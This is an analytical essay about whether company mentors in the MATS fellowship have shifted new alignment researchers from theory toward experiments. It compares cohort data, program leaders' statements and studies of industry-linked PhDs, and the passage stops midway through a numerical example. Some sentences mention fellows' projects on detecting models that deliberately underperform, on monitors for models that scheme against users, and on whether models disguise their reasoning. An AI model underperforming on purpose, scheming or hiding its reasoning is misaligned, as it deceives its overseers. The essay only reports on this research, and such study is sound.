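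Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more convincing than relying on anyone's recollection. Suppose a company has ten places and 20 finalists whom its mentors can barely tell apart, and two years later four of the ten fellows work at the company. If three of the ten rejected finalists also work there, the fellowship made little difference, but if none do, it probably made a large one. MATS has mentors rank their applicants, so it could check across many streams whether those just above the line went to their mentor's employer more often than those just below it, and whether the gap was larger in company streams. MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply, and some get in later. The analysis would need to count them by their first result to avoid hiding part of the effect.

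That comparison would still not show what happened to the company's other candidates. If Anthropic has money for 20 new safety researchers and fills half the posts with fellows, the fellowship may change who gets the jobs without adding any researchers. The effect on the field's research would then depend on how the fellows who were hired differ from the people they displaced, and on what those people did instead. If the displaced candidates would have run much the same experiments at Anthropic, the company's research changes little. If one of them was a theorist who had trained for an experimental job and now returns to theory, the field could end up with slightly more theoretical work.

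## Whether theoretical and long-horizon work has lost share

Theory probably makes up a much smaller share of MATS than it did in 2022. Most of the decline seems to have happened early, when there were fewer company mentors than there are now. MATS has the longest public record of what newcomers work on, but it has changed its categories several times, so comparisons between cohorts are rough.

### A programme for alignment theory

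The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which first ran MATS, called it the ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program. In its call for the summer 2022 cohort, SERI (2022) recommended working with a mentor as the quickest way to learn "alignment theory research", and hoped that shared housing and offices would create a strong community of theorists. By May 2026 MATS had dropped "Theory" from its name and stood for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security".

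SERI also generally preferred that newcomers spend their first months on an established mentor's agenda rather than their own. So the choice of mentors has largely determined the mix of research from the start, including when many mentors were theorists.

### Mentors and fellows since 2022

The nearest thing to a consistent category is "AI agency", a MATS track that covered agent foundations and related subjects, including shard theory. It is broader than theory because it includes cooperation between AI systems, which people can study by running experiments on language models. It also leaves out some theorists, such as those who study the mathematics of neural networks.

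MATS published its own count of agency mentors for winter 2024–25. The earlier counts in the table come from classifying the mentors MATS announced under the same definition, based on what each person was best known for. Someone else might classify one or two people in each cohort differently. A dash means there is no comparable count.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors in agency areas | Fellows or posters in agency areas |
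|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 2 of 6 named (33%) | – |
| Winter 2022–23 | – | 10 of 17 named (59%) | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 4 of 15 (27%) | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 5 of 23 (22%) | 8% of fellows, agent foundations only |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 6 of 38 (16%) | 10 of 77 fellows (13%) |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | – | 9 of 71 posters (13%) |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | – | 6 of 54 posters (11%) |

The biggest fall came between winter 2022–23 and summer 2023. SERI (2022) announced Nate Soares, Vanessa Kosoy, Stuart Armstrong and Andrew Critch, all known for theory, among its mentors for that winter. None of them mentored the following summer. In all, six of the ten agency mentors dropped off the list, and none of the five new mentors worked mainly in those areas.

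MATS rejected few, if any, of these theorists in favour of experimenters. In the discussion of *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023), Ryan Kidd said that only about two people had offered to mentor and not received MATS's support. Most of the missing theorists must have chosen not to mentor that summer, or perhaps nobody had asked them. Kosoy came back the next winter, so looking at a single cohort can make a change seem larger than it is.

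The share also depends on which work is counted. In winter 2023–24, three mentors outside the agency areas (David Dalrymple, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland) had heavily mathematical agendas. Adding them would raise that winter's share from 22% to 35%, still well below the 59% of a year earlier.

The later figures look almost flat because they count posters rather than fellows. In MATS's (2025) list of summer 2025 projects, all nine agency posters had a single author, while many of the others had two or three. Nine of 98 fellows is 9%, not 13%. If the six agency posters in winter 2026 also had one author each, their share of fellows was 7%. The fall from 13% to 9% or less involves only a few people, though, so it could easily be chance.

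Not all of these projects were theoretical. Four of the nine in summer 2025 were experiments on language models, including one on how well isolated models can predict each other's choices. The other five included a mathematical theory of agents made up of smaller agents and a method for planning without committing to one theory of rational choice. In the winter 2026 list from MATS (2026), at least four of the six agency projects were theoretical. One found that an agent can get stuck in a stable pattern of distrusting its own past and future selves. Counting only the theoretical projects, theory made up about 7% of posters in both cohorts.

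The only figures for summer 2026 are from admissions, and they show which tracks applicants selected, not what they went on to do. The MATS listing for winter 2027 has about 60 distinct streams across all tracks, six of them under Theory. That proportion, about one in ten, is similar to the recent share of posters, but streams vary greatly in size.

### Kidd's account of the shift

Kidd described the same change in a public exchange before the winter 2026 programme. A critic had argued that the typical fellow had become worse at thinking about AI risk. Kidd disagreed, and suggested that the critic was instead noticing a growing move at MATS from theoretical toward empirical mentors and agendas. Kidd would bet that the average fellow now spends much more time on machine learning experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and considered this a good thing.

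Kidd also thought that Connectors had become a smaller fraction of each cohort, but that the number of strong ones had generally risen because the programme had grown and had considered diversity when choosing mentors.

Kidd's testimony is useful because Kidd has seen every cohort, but it included no counts. In the same exchange, Kidd said that mentors' ratings of fellows' technical ability had consistently increased. When MATS later analysed overall ratings from its sixth to ninth cohorts, the averages were nearly constant, at 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10. Overall ratings aren't the same as technical ratings, and ratings may have risen before the sixth cohort, but Kidd's impression about Connectors should also be checked against data.

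Strong Connectors could also have become more common without an increase in theorists, because many Connectors run experiments. The available counts show no growth in the agency category after 2024. It had ten fellows in winter 2024–25 and nine the next summer, although the cohort had grown by 21.

### Share and number

The number of theorists can grow while their share falls. If one cohort has 10 theorists among 50 fellows and the next has 15 among 120, the share drops from 20% to 12.5%. The second cohort is still better for anyone who cares about how many people are working on proofs.

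The same arithmetic applies to the field. MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers around the time of its winter 2023–24 programme, and worried that a cohort of 60 was large enough to change the field's composition. Suppose 100 of those 500 were theorists, and the 120 fellows in the example, 15 of them theorists, then joined the field. Theorists would fall from 20% of researchers to 18.5% (115 of 620), even if none of the original 100 stopped doing theory.

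Whether the extra experimenters were drawn away from theory depends on what they would have done otherwise. At the start of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, 24% of fellows said they would most likely have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they would most likely have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Training people who would have worked outside alignment to run safety experiments doesn't take them away from theory. Some of the independent researchers might have done theoretical work, but MATS didn't ask what kind of research they had in mind.

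These counts leave out people who never apply. One reader of the exchange with Kidd had no doctorate or coding skills and had looked for a mentor who would leave room for simply thinking about intelligence. Most mentors seemed to want specific hypotheses tested, and the reader felt unsure about applying at all. A programme with few theory places may attract few theorists, and its organisers may then see little reason to add more places.

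The estimate of 500 researchers isn't broken down by agenda, so it can't show whether the field changed as MATS did. MATS doesn't represent the whole field well, because it trains newcomers, and many established theorists have never mentored there. Extrapolating from its cohorts would probably overstate how fast the field is changing, since the researchers already in the field turn over more slowly than the cohorts do.

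### Long-horizon work

None of these series measures long-horizon work. MATS sorts projects by subject or method, not by how long they are expected to take. For example, it defines its Empirical track by the use of machine learning experiments, which could take a week or three years.

The time fellows have for research is easier to track, and it has increased. The main research phase lasted eight weeks in the summers of 2022 and 2023, and now lasts 10 to 12 weeks. The extension that Rocket and colleagues described in 2023 lasted four months, while MATS now offers extensions of 6 to 12 months. The residency that MATS announced in August 2026 can last up to two years. Fellows therefore had more opportunity for slower work over the same years that theory lost share, which is another reason to consider theoretical and long-horizon work separately.

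More time doesn't guarantee more ambitious projects. In 2024, MATS expected fellows to spend its extension turning their research into publications and planning their careers. A fellow who spends six months improving a summer experiment isn't doing long-horizon work.

MATS could easily measure project horizons directly by asking fellows to state in their research plans when they expect a first presentable result, then comparing those dates across cohorts.

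### Rival explanations

Several things changed while theory was losing share. Each would leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Company mentors | Theory shrinks as company mentors multiply, and similar fellows do different work under them |
| Better models | Experiments spread among all kinds of mentors, especially on behaviour that older models lacked |
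| Shorter timelines | Slow projects lose ground, whether theoretical or empirical, and policy work gains |
| Funders' preferences | The mix follows the grants, whoever employs the mentors |
| Theorists changing their minds | The same people turn to experiments without changing employer |
| Theory groups closing or opening | Theory falls or rises abruptly when a group changes course |

Company mentors are unlikely to have caused the early drop in the agency share, which fell most in summer 2023. Only one of that summer's five new mentors, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, worked at a frontier company. Anthropic's group of about a dozen mentors came later, when the share fell by much less. Company mentors may still have kept theory from recovering, since a place that goes to a large company stream can't also go to a theorist.

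The summer 2025 projects also allow a small comparison between employers. Seven mentors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Perez, Evan Hubinger, Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Alex Turner, Mary Phuong and David Lindner) supervised 14 of the posters, all of them experiments on AI models. Three mentors at organisations that train no frontier models (Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Owain Evans of Truthful AI) supervised four, also all experiments. The subjects were similar too. Phuong's fellows tried to detect models that deliberately underperform, and Hobbhahn's built monitors to catch models that scheme against their users.

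Company mentors can also supervise theory. Michael Dennis, also of Google DeepMind, mentored two of that summer's five theoretical posters. The sample is small, and fellows chose their mentors, so the employer could have a real effect that these numbers don't show. But the numbers fit the view that a mentor's field matters more than the mentor's employer.

Improvements in models explain the pattern more easily. Six of the summer 2025 posters were about the reasoning that models write before they answer: whether it is faithful, whether models can control or disguise it, and how training affects it. Their mentors came from inside and outside the companies. Few people would have chosen these topics in summer 2022, when models wrote much less reasoning worth monitoring. Researchers who want to understand deception can now run experiments on current models, whereas before they could only make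 arguments about future systems.

Under this explanation, theory could lose share even if no one abandoned it. The main predictions are that new entrants will prefer experiments and that theory will hold up better in absolute numbers than as a share of the field. The agency counts since 2024 roughly fit these predictions, but there are too few to conclude much from them.

Timelines are people's estimates of how soon very capable AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in three years has little reason to begin a ten-year theory. Short timelines should also discourage long experimental projects and push people toward policy, where results might matter sooner. Governance did grow at MATS, which had mostly left it out before 2024. It accounted for 10% of fellows in winter 2024–25 and 15% of posters in winter 2026. But this growth is weak evidence about fellows' own timelines, because MATS chose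 to add governance mentors that it thought were needed. Longer extensions are evidence against this explanation. Testing it properly would require asking applicants for their timelines and then seeing what they chose to work on.

Funders had at least some effect. In the 2023 discussion with readers, Kidd called the mentor portfolio "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders" and was looking for other funders who would support more speculative research. Kidd later denied that funding decided the choice of mentors. The two statements differ a little, but they are compatible if the funders influenced the overall mix without vetting individuals. Kidd also largely shared the funders' preferences. MATS was mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, meaning work on systems built by current methods, and Kidd thought projects that often "touch reality" usually had the highest expected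 value. Because Kidd and the funders largely favoured the same projects, the record can't show whether funding or Kidd's own views mattered more.

Funders can also protect a neglected subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation pays for researchers to attend MATS and PIBBSS, another research fellowship, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. MATS classes cooperative AI as agency research, so a single funder can raise that category's share without necessarily raising the share of theoretical work. For example, one PIBBSS fellow the foundation describes ran an experiment on current models, studying how norms of cooperation evolve among language model agents.

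MATS's own decisions can quickly change which subjects its fellows work on. After interpretability featured in 52% of talks in winter 2023–24, MATS decided to reduce it and add more evaluations, oversight and control. A year later, 23% of fellows had interpretability mentors. Shares of talks and fellows aren't directly comparable, but few other influences could plausibly have caused such a large change in one year. Theory gained little, because MATS mostly replaced one kind of experimental work with others.

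Some theorists began supervising experiments. In summer 2022 Hubinger, then at MIRI, supervised the work that led to Johannes Treutlein's theoretical paper on honest prediction. In summer 2025 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, supervised one fellow who was testing whether models notice evaluations and another who was studying how misalignment spreads during training. The change of employer could explain the difference, but so could three years of improvement in models. Turner's case is more informative because the shift came before the move to Google DeepMind. Turner was known for theoretical work on why agents seek power, but Turner's fellows were already experimenting on maze-solving networks in winter 2022–23.

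Francis Rhys Ward may also have moved from theory to experiments. The summer 2024 outputs listed by MATS include a paper by a fellow, Ward and others that extends a mathematical model of how agents reason about each other's beliefs and proves that certain equilibria exist. Both posters that Ward mentored a year later were experiments on language models, and Ward's winter 2027 stream is in the Empirical track only. Ward may simply have offered different projects in different years. But if many mentors have moved from theory to experiments, the number of theorists will have fallen as well as their share.

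When a research group closes or changes direction, the field can lose several theorists at once. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit) was long the best-known centre for agent foundations, and at least five MATS alumni did a more experimental version of that work there. By 2024 MIRI was turning toward technical governance, and one of the five, Peter Barnett, began working on that instead. No frontier company was involved in MIRI's shift, which came too late to explain the missing mentors of summer 2023 but left later theorists with fewer places to work.

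Other groups have opened or grown, which has kept some theoretical work going but has not restored its earlier share. MATS already had mentors from ARC in 2022, and ARC now takes several theory fellows at a time. Timaeus began after its leader, Hoogland, completed a fellowship.

Better models and the choices of MATS and its funders account for more of the pattern than company mentors do, but the evidence is too coarse to put a percentage on any of these factors. The factors also affect one another, since the companies built the better models and employ many of the people whose judgement funders trust.

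### A test of the mentor's employer

To isolate the employer's effect, a study should hold the research method fixed. Comparing Anthropic's fellows with ARC's would mostly show the difference between experiments and mathematics. A fairer test would compare mentors who do empirical work at companies with those who do it elsewhere, such as at Redwood or UK AISI.

The fellows also need to be alike. MATS could start with applicants who had listed both a company stream and a non-company empirical stream as preferences, and whom the mentors of both streams had ranked. Each was willing to work in either stream and good enough for both. Where the mentors had no strong preference, MATS could assign fellows by lottery. Without a lottery, it could compare those who ended up in the company stream with those who ended up in the other.

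MATS already has much of the relevant data. According to MATS, its records cover applications, mentor evaluations, alumni publications and an alumni survey. Its summer 2026 data also include applicants' ranked lists and final placements.

Matching fellows by application scores alone would not be enough. Application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, so two fellows with the same scores may be very different researchers. Requiring both mentors to have ranked the fellow captures some of what the scores miss.

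The study would need a measure of interest in theory before anyone meets a mentor. Applicants could describe the project they would most like to do, and reviewers who don't know where they ended up could classify the answers. Two years later, the reviewers could classify each person's current research in the same way, with the names of mentors and employers removed. The effect of the employer is then the difference between the two groups' changes:

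effect = (company group after − company group before) − (other group after − other group before)

Suppose 30% of each group want to do theoretical work at the start, and two years later 12% of the company group and 18% of the other group are doing it. The share fell by 18 percentage points in the company group and 12 in the other, so the employer accounts for 6 points of the fall. The other 12 points are due to conditions both groups share, including short projects, better models and the job market. Someone who looked only at the company's fellows would attribute all 18 points to their mentors, which is three times the employer's effect.

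An effect that small would be hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 550 people in each group to distinguish 12% from 18%, or 1,100 in total, and MATS has only 631 alumni. Distinguishing 10% from 30% would take only about 60 in each group. MATS could therefore find out within a few years whether company mentors have a large effect, but it would need help from other fellowships to detect a modest one.

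Recording who proposed each project would also help. In summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues found that about a quarter of fellows had "total creative control" over their research direction, while another quarter were assigned a project or picked one from a list. If company fellows move away from theory only when the mentor supplies the project, the mentor is probably steering them. If they move just as far when they choose their own project, the prospect of a job at the company is a more likely explanation.

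Fellows also share offices, so someone with a mentor at Redwood may hear about Anthropic's projects over lunch. This would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any effect. It would help to follow a third group, applicants who narrowly missed a place, because most of them would have had no mentor or office but faced the same job market.

A study could test the employer's effect without a lottery by comparing mentors' projects before and after they joined a company with those of similar mentors who didn't move over the same years. Hubinger's case alone can't settle the matter. But if the fellows of a dozen mentors moved away from theory just after those mentors joined a company, and the fellows of mentors who stayed did not, it would be hard to rule out the employer as a cause.

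## What ties to industry have done to research choice in other fields

Companies helped supervise doctoral students long before alignment fellowships existed, and several European countries have national schemes for it. Researchers there have had time to study how a company's involvement affects what students work on and where they go next.

The usual arrangement is an industrial doctorate, in which a university, a company and a student share a project for three or four years. The company often employs the student. Its experts may sit on the supervisory committee, help design the curriculum or define the research topic, according to *Industrial doctorates* (2026), a literature review. Company supervisors therefore vary in how much they influence a project, as company mentors do in alignment.

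### Doctoral students with company supervisors

*How does working on university–industry collaborative projects affect science and engineering doctorates' careers?* (Lee and Miozzo, 2014) is the study that best fits the claim about company mentors. It surveyed people with doctorates in engineering and the physical sciences from one UK research university about their projects and later jobs. It found some evidence that projects involving a company focused more often on that company's own technical problems or prototypes, and less often on risky ideas or general questions in the subject. These projects also produced fewer journal papers. Their graduates had an advantage in private-sector careers, and there were weak signs of a disadvantage in universities and public research.

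The sample was small, and students who wanted a job in industry may have sought out these projects. Selection could then explain both the topics and the careers.

Studies of professors are more reassuring, mostly finding that those who work with industry publish at least as much as their colleagues. But Lee and Miozzo point out that a professor can run a company's project alongside several others, while a doctoral student usually has only one project. Alignment fellows also usually have only one, so the results for students are a better guide to how industry ties might affect them.

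Even among students, the evidence is mixed. In *Market-pull or research push?*, Plantec, Cabanes and colleagues (2021) examined 635 doctoral projects in CIFRE, a French scheme for PhDs with companies. They sorted the projects by their initial aims (meeting a company's needs, making scientific discoveries, or both) and then looked at the papers and patents that followed. Projects aimed only at a company's needs did better commercially than those aimed only at discovery and about as well scientifically, though the researchers had expected the discovery projects to do better scientifically. Projects with both aims had the best scientific results and about as many patents as those aimed only at a company's needs.

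All 635 projects had a company partner, so this comparison can't show what the students would have done without one, but it suggests that a question can be useful to a company and still lead to good science. Some alignment experiments have both aims. For example, a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers could help a developer monitor its models and explain something about how they work.

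Plantec and colleagues also describe three earlier studies of doctoral students:

- Gaughan and Robin studied 807 people with PhDs in the life sciences and physics, and found that taking part in CIFRE had no effect on how much students published.
- Salimi and colleagues studied 448 students at Eindhoven University of Technology. Those in collaborative projects published more and received more citations, but many of the projects were with the same large local company.
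- Broström surveyed students from Sweden's 2006 cohort and found a trade-off between getting the research content one wants and producing academically successful PhDs.

None of these results settles whether ties to industry change what students research, because a student can publish as many papers on a company's question as on their own. A field could therefore narrow without any fall in publications. Lee and Miozzo's evidence on topics is more relevant, even though their sample was smaller.

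The published version of the French study, *Early-career academic engagement in university–industry collaborative PhDs* (2023), adds that students' taste for science or industry is critical to how a project's aims relate to its results, and that this taste can change during the project. Selection and steering could therefore both affect the same group of students.

It isn't obvious whether a fellowship of a few months would have more or less effect than a doctorate. A doctoral student has time to finish the company's task and then pursue their own question, which a fellow can seldom do in twelve weeks. But a fellow has much less time to absorb a company's view of what matters.

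Company supervisors' motives may differ too. Ratier, Plantec and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap*, found that industrial supervisors without PhDs often take part to solve a particular problem for their organisation or to gain standing within it. Company mentors in alignment are mostly working researchers, so they may care more about the research itself, though a mentor with a backlog of experiments may also take part to get them done.

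### Company money and company contact

Philanthropy pays for many alignment fellowships. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, MATS and similar programmes depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. This funding might protect fellows from company influence, since their mentors' companies aren't paying them.

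*Industry-funding for Ph.D. students* (Muscio and Shibayama, 2023), an Italian study, used a questionnaire sent to 23,500 people who had been PhD students between 2008 and 2014. Private funding alone had no clear effect on whether students took a job in the private sector, but it made them more likely to do so if they had also had the opportunity to collaborate with a company during the PhD.

A MATS fellow with a mentor at Anthropic or Google DeepMind has that contact every week, whoever pays the stipend. But the Italian finding is about money combined with contact, so it doesn't show that contact alone would have the same effect. It is also about where people later worked, and a student can join a company without changing topic.

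UC Davis' *Do Funding Sources Shape Research, Stifle Communication?* describes a 1996 study of life science professors by David Blumenthal and colleagues. Professors with research ties to industry were twice as likely as others to say they had considered commercial matters when choosing topics, though some may have formed those ties because they already had commercial interests. In alignment, a fellow might choose a topic because a developer could use the result, even if nobody could patent or sell it.

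IEEE Spectrum's *Academic Inventions Funded by Industry Benefit Innovation* reports a more favourable finding from two decades of University of California data. Industry funding may be less likely than many experts had assumed to produce inventions with narrow uses that exclusive licences keep from others. Alignment fellows who publish their results and code probably also make it easy for others to build on their work. But data on inventions can't show whether researchers gave up theoretical questions that would never have led to an invention.

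### What researchers give up for freedom

If researchers value choosing their own questions, we would expect them to accept lower pay to do so. This is hard to test by comparing salaries, because the best researchers may get offers with both more money and more freedom.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. Among offers made to the same person, jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, even when only non-academic offers were compared. The pattern didn't hold up without this comparison within each person. In a later paper, Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein put the difference at roughly 20–30% of salary.

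The result probably understates how much some people value freedom. Someone who would never work for a company doesn't apply to one, so a comparison of offers doesn't include their preference.

Alignment researchers may have to give up even more pay for the freedom to choose their research. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Many of those employees are experienced, so the gap isn't a fair estimate of what one person would give up by being a student. But a mathematician with an offer from OpenAI could easily lose much more than 30% of their pay by doing a PhD on trust between reasoning processes instead. If so, pay may draw some people away from theory even when no mentor steers them away from it.

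### When a question should move to a company

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) builds its model on the same preference for freedom. A company can tell its researchers to work on the next useful step in a project. A university can pay researchers less because it lets them choose what to work on, but they may not choose that step. The model compares the value of the two arrangements at each stage of a long project.

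Let *G* be the expected gain from having one more researcher work on the next step for a year, and *a* the chance that a researcher who is free to choose will work on it. Then:

- Company's return = *G* − company wage
- University's return = *a* × *G* − university wage

The company does better by directing people when the value of the work it gains, (1 − *a*) × *G*, is greater than the extra pay they demand.

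Suppose a drug will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. After the first stage, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will succeed, so completing that stage is worth about $10 million. Company researchers cost $200,000 a year and university researchers $100,000. Those figures come from the paper. Assume also, as an addition to the paper's example, that one more researcher on the next step raises its chance of success by 2 percentage points, and that researchers who are free to choose their work choose that step 80% of the time.

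| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of completing the stage | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Expected gain from one more researcher on the next step | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Company's return after wages | $0 | $199.8 million |
| University's return after wages | $60,000 | $159.9 million |

At the first stage, the company only breaks even, while the university makes a net gain. By the last stage, wages hardly matter, and the 20% chance that a researcher will work on something else costs the university $40 million. With these numbers, the company does better than the university once the expected gain exceeds $500,000.

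Aghion and colleagues conclude that companies should take over a line of research only in its later stages. A company that takes over too early may hire too few people because it pays higher wages.

A company may also ignore promising side questions. Suppose an idea could lead to an applied project two stages from a payoff or a more basic one five stages away. The basic project might be worth more at university wages but lose money at company wages. A company would put everyone on the applied project, while university researchers would probably make some progress on both. The evidence for this is thin. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its core business, and accept that this isn't a sharp test.

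Applied to alignment, the model implies that a company should direct work on an experiment that could improve a monitor next year, but that researchers should be free to choose work on a definition of trust that may take many more steps to become useful. The comparison is loose, but it gives some support to the worry about long-horizon theory.

In the model, a researcher's employer matters only because companies direct their researchers and universities don't. Alignment non-profits don't fit that division, because Redwood and ARC also set or limit their fellows' projects. A fellow who moved from Anthropic to Redwood wouldn't gain the freedom that university researchers have in the model.

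Newcomers may also be less attached to their own ideas than the researchers in the model, where the wage premium exists because people dislike giving up the work they prefer. A fellow who came to a mentor for help choosing a question may be happy to accept one, and in the model, it is better to direct research earlier when researchers mind it less. Finally, the payoffs in the model are financial, but a philanthropist can pay for early research that will never make money, and a company's safety team may value a result for reasons other than profit.

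Companies don't always direct their researchers closely. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google apparently let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. In an extension of their model, managers must make an effort to learn enough about a project to direct it. That effort is more worthwhile when the payoff is near, so researchers have less freedom as a project approaches the market.

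Jacob Hilton's experience fits this prediction. Hilton, who now runs ARC, studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and told Transformer that there was still room then for research without a commercial application. Hilton thought that insulation from commercial pressure would probably be different now. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but if the model is right, companies could more closely direct research they once left alone as they sell more of their products.

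### Narrowing in AI research

Companies have also taken a larger role in AI research. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Neil Thompson of MIT, who helped document industry's growing lead, told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out".

Alignment research may respond to this differently from other AI research. Academics who can't afford to train large models could turn to questions that need little computing power, including theoretical ones. Universities might then produce more theory, even as a larger share of new PhDs went to companies.

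A separate question is whether companies' research is narrower. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to sort AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into topics based on their abstracts. They measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. On most of their measures, diversity rose after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017.

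Repeated samples of 1,000 papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure than samples of 1,000 papers without one. Companies focused more on computer vision, language and recommendation systems, and less on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

The difference was much less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions, taking account of how much each published. Of their 18 estimates, 15 pointed to less diversity at companies than elsewhere, but only five were statistically significant. Some leading universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, were among the least diverse institutions, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities also collaborated heavily with companies. Industry may have influenced their choice of topics,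 or the universities and companies may have been interested in the same successful methods.

Companies could also affect what others study through the attention their papers receive. Papers with a company author had about 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. The gap remained roughly twofold after Klinger and colleagues accounted for topic, year and number of institutions. They call their analysis descriptive, because it can't show that companies caused other researchers to change direction.

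The study by Klinger and colleagues is also an imperfect guide to alignment, because its data end before most of the fellowships began and it didn't treat alignment as a separate topic. Companies' narrower range of topics didn't mean that they neglected every safety problem, since they were more likely than universities to study adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Diversity also isn't always good, and Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may come from inertia, or from academics lacking the skills and equipment to use better methods.

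### Publication rules and fashionable topics

Companies can also influence topics by controlling what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," the former employee said. The concern was that researchers would avoid work they didn't expect to be allowed to publish.

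Doctoral students with company partners don't always face this problem. Lee and Miozzo cite a study by Thune, who interviewed 25 such students and found no evidence of publication delays or trouble over intellectual property. Alignment fellows may be more like these students than like OpenAI's staff, since the fellows mostly use public tools and aim to publish. But a fellow who hopes to join the company could avoid a topic that its staff would find hard to publish on.

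Fashion can spread a topic even further, as it did with mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students in need of advisers had pushed some academics into the subject. If Hendrycks is right, Anthropic affected what these academics worked on through students it had never mentored.

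## Whether the shift toward company priorities helps or harms alignment

Fellows may be running more of the experiments that frontier companies want and proving fewer theorems. This shift would be good for alignment if the field needs those experiments most. People who know the fellowships well disagree, often in public, about whether it does.

### Executors and strategists

Kidd (2025) argued in *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* that the field should give more status to people who start organisations and training programmes. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected that fast growth attracts people who learn to look like what selectors want, and he thought this was already happening at MATS.

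Habryka argued that the organisations that want machine learning researchers have the most resources and offer some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs anywhere. If people treat MATS as a pipeline into those jobs, it will face "huge amounts of pressure to produce line-worker talent", meaning people who carry out research well but may not be able to judge which research the field needs. Habryka also suspected that more and more mentors were looking mainly for machine learning skill, in which case their ratings wouldn't reveal the problem.

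Kidd agreed with that reading of the ratings but called the mentors' focus on research execution "a feature, not a bug". The mentors whom MATS's panel rates highly want people who can get research done. Kidd added that most of the technical mentors Habryka admires also seem to think people can learn strategy on the job.

Habryka accepted that people often can, but said that good researchers don't necessarily know what matters most for the field. This seems right, and it makes the choice of job more important. A fellow who learns strategy at Anthropic will learn it largely from people who have already decided that Anthropic is a good place to do alignment research. Redwood's staff presumably have a similar bias toward Redwood, but Redwood hires far fewer people.

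Habryka's description of the fellows is less well supported. Habryka claimed that by the end of a MATS programme, half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts called this "sadly somewhat true". This participant had met a few fellows who had apparently never thought about the question, but said that most were very concerned. The participant guessed that quality had slipped slightly, and said the earlier cohort had more people who stood out but also more who were very incompetent.

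If a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work, the average fellow could improve while the programme achieves less. The commenter who suggested this described it as 80% armchair reasoning.

In a related discussion, a defender of the current approach argued that most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field mainly needs people to carry them out. One critic replied that this had been true for years, and that fellows who understood AI risk better might work on something other than the ideas on their mentors' lists. Another critic thought good ideas were scarce, because hardly any seem likely to solve alignment. The two sides mean different things by a good idea, since an idea can be worth a three-month experiment even if it is unlikely to solve the whole problem.

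A harsher critic wrote that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd said this meant two people, one of whom had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. He said MATS had considered the expert panel's views and feedback from past fellows when making the decision. The critic confirmed that they had meant those two, called the original comment low-effort, and said MATS was the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered. They still didn't think deferring to a committee excused MATS from deciding for itself which research matters.

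### Solving the problems that leaders understand

Wei Dai's objection would apply even if every fellow had excellent judgement and did excellent work. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, divides safety problems into those that company leaders and policymakers understand and those that are obscure to them. The argument has four steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI, or allow others to, while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
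2. Researchers who solve such a problem therefore bring deployment forward.
3. Leaders may well deploy while obscure problems remain unsolved, because they don't see them.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the obscure problems.

Dai concludes that work on well-understood problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may even make one more likely. Dai thinks it would be better to work on obscure problems, and best to make leaders understand these problems, which would be almost as good as solving them.

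Dai's examples of well-understood problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons or express a wish to wipe out humanity. The essay gives no examples of obscure problems, because Dai expected most readers to dismiss them as unreal and get distracted. Many of the obscure problems Dai listed later are philosophical, such as how to make an AI competent at philosophy.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first step. Suppose a powerful AI will be ready in year 5. Researchers are on course to solve an obscure problem in year 7 and an understood one in year 8. A new group of fellows could bring either solution forward to year 5. The risk of catastrophe from releasing the AI is 30% if both problems are unsolved, 20% if only the understood one is unsolved, and 10% if only the obscure one is unsolved.

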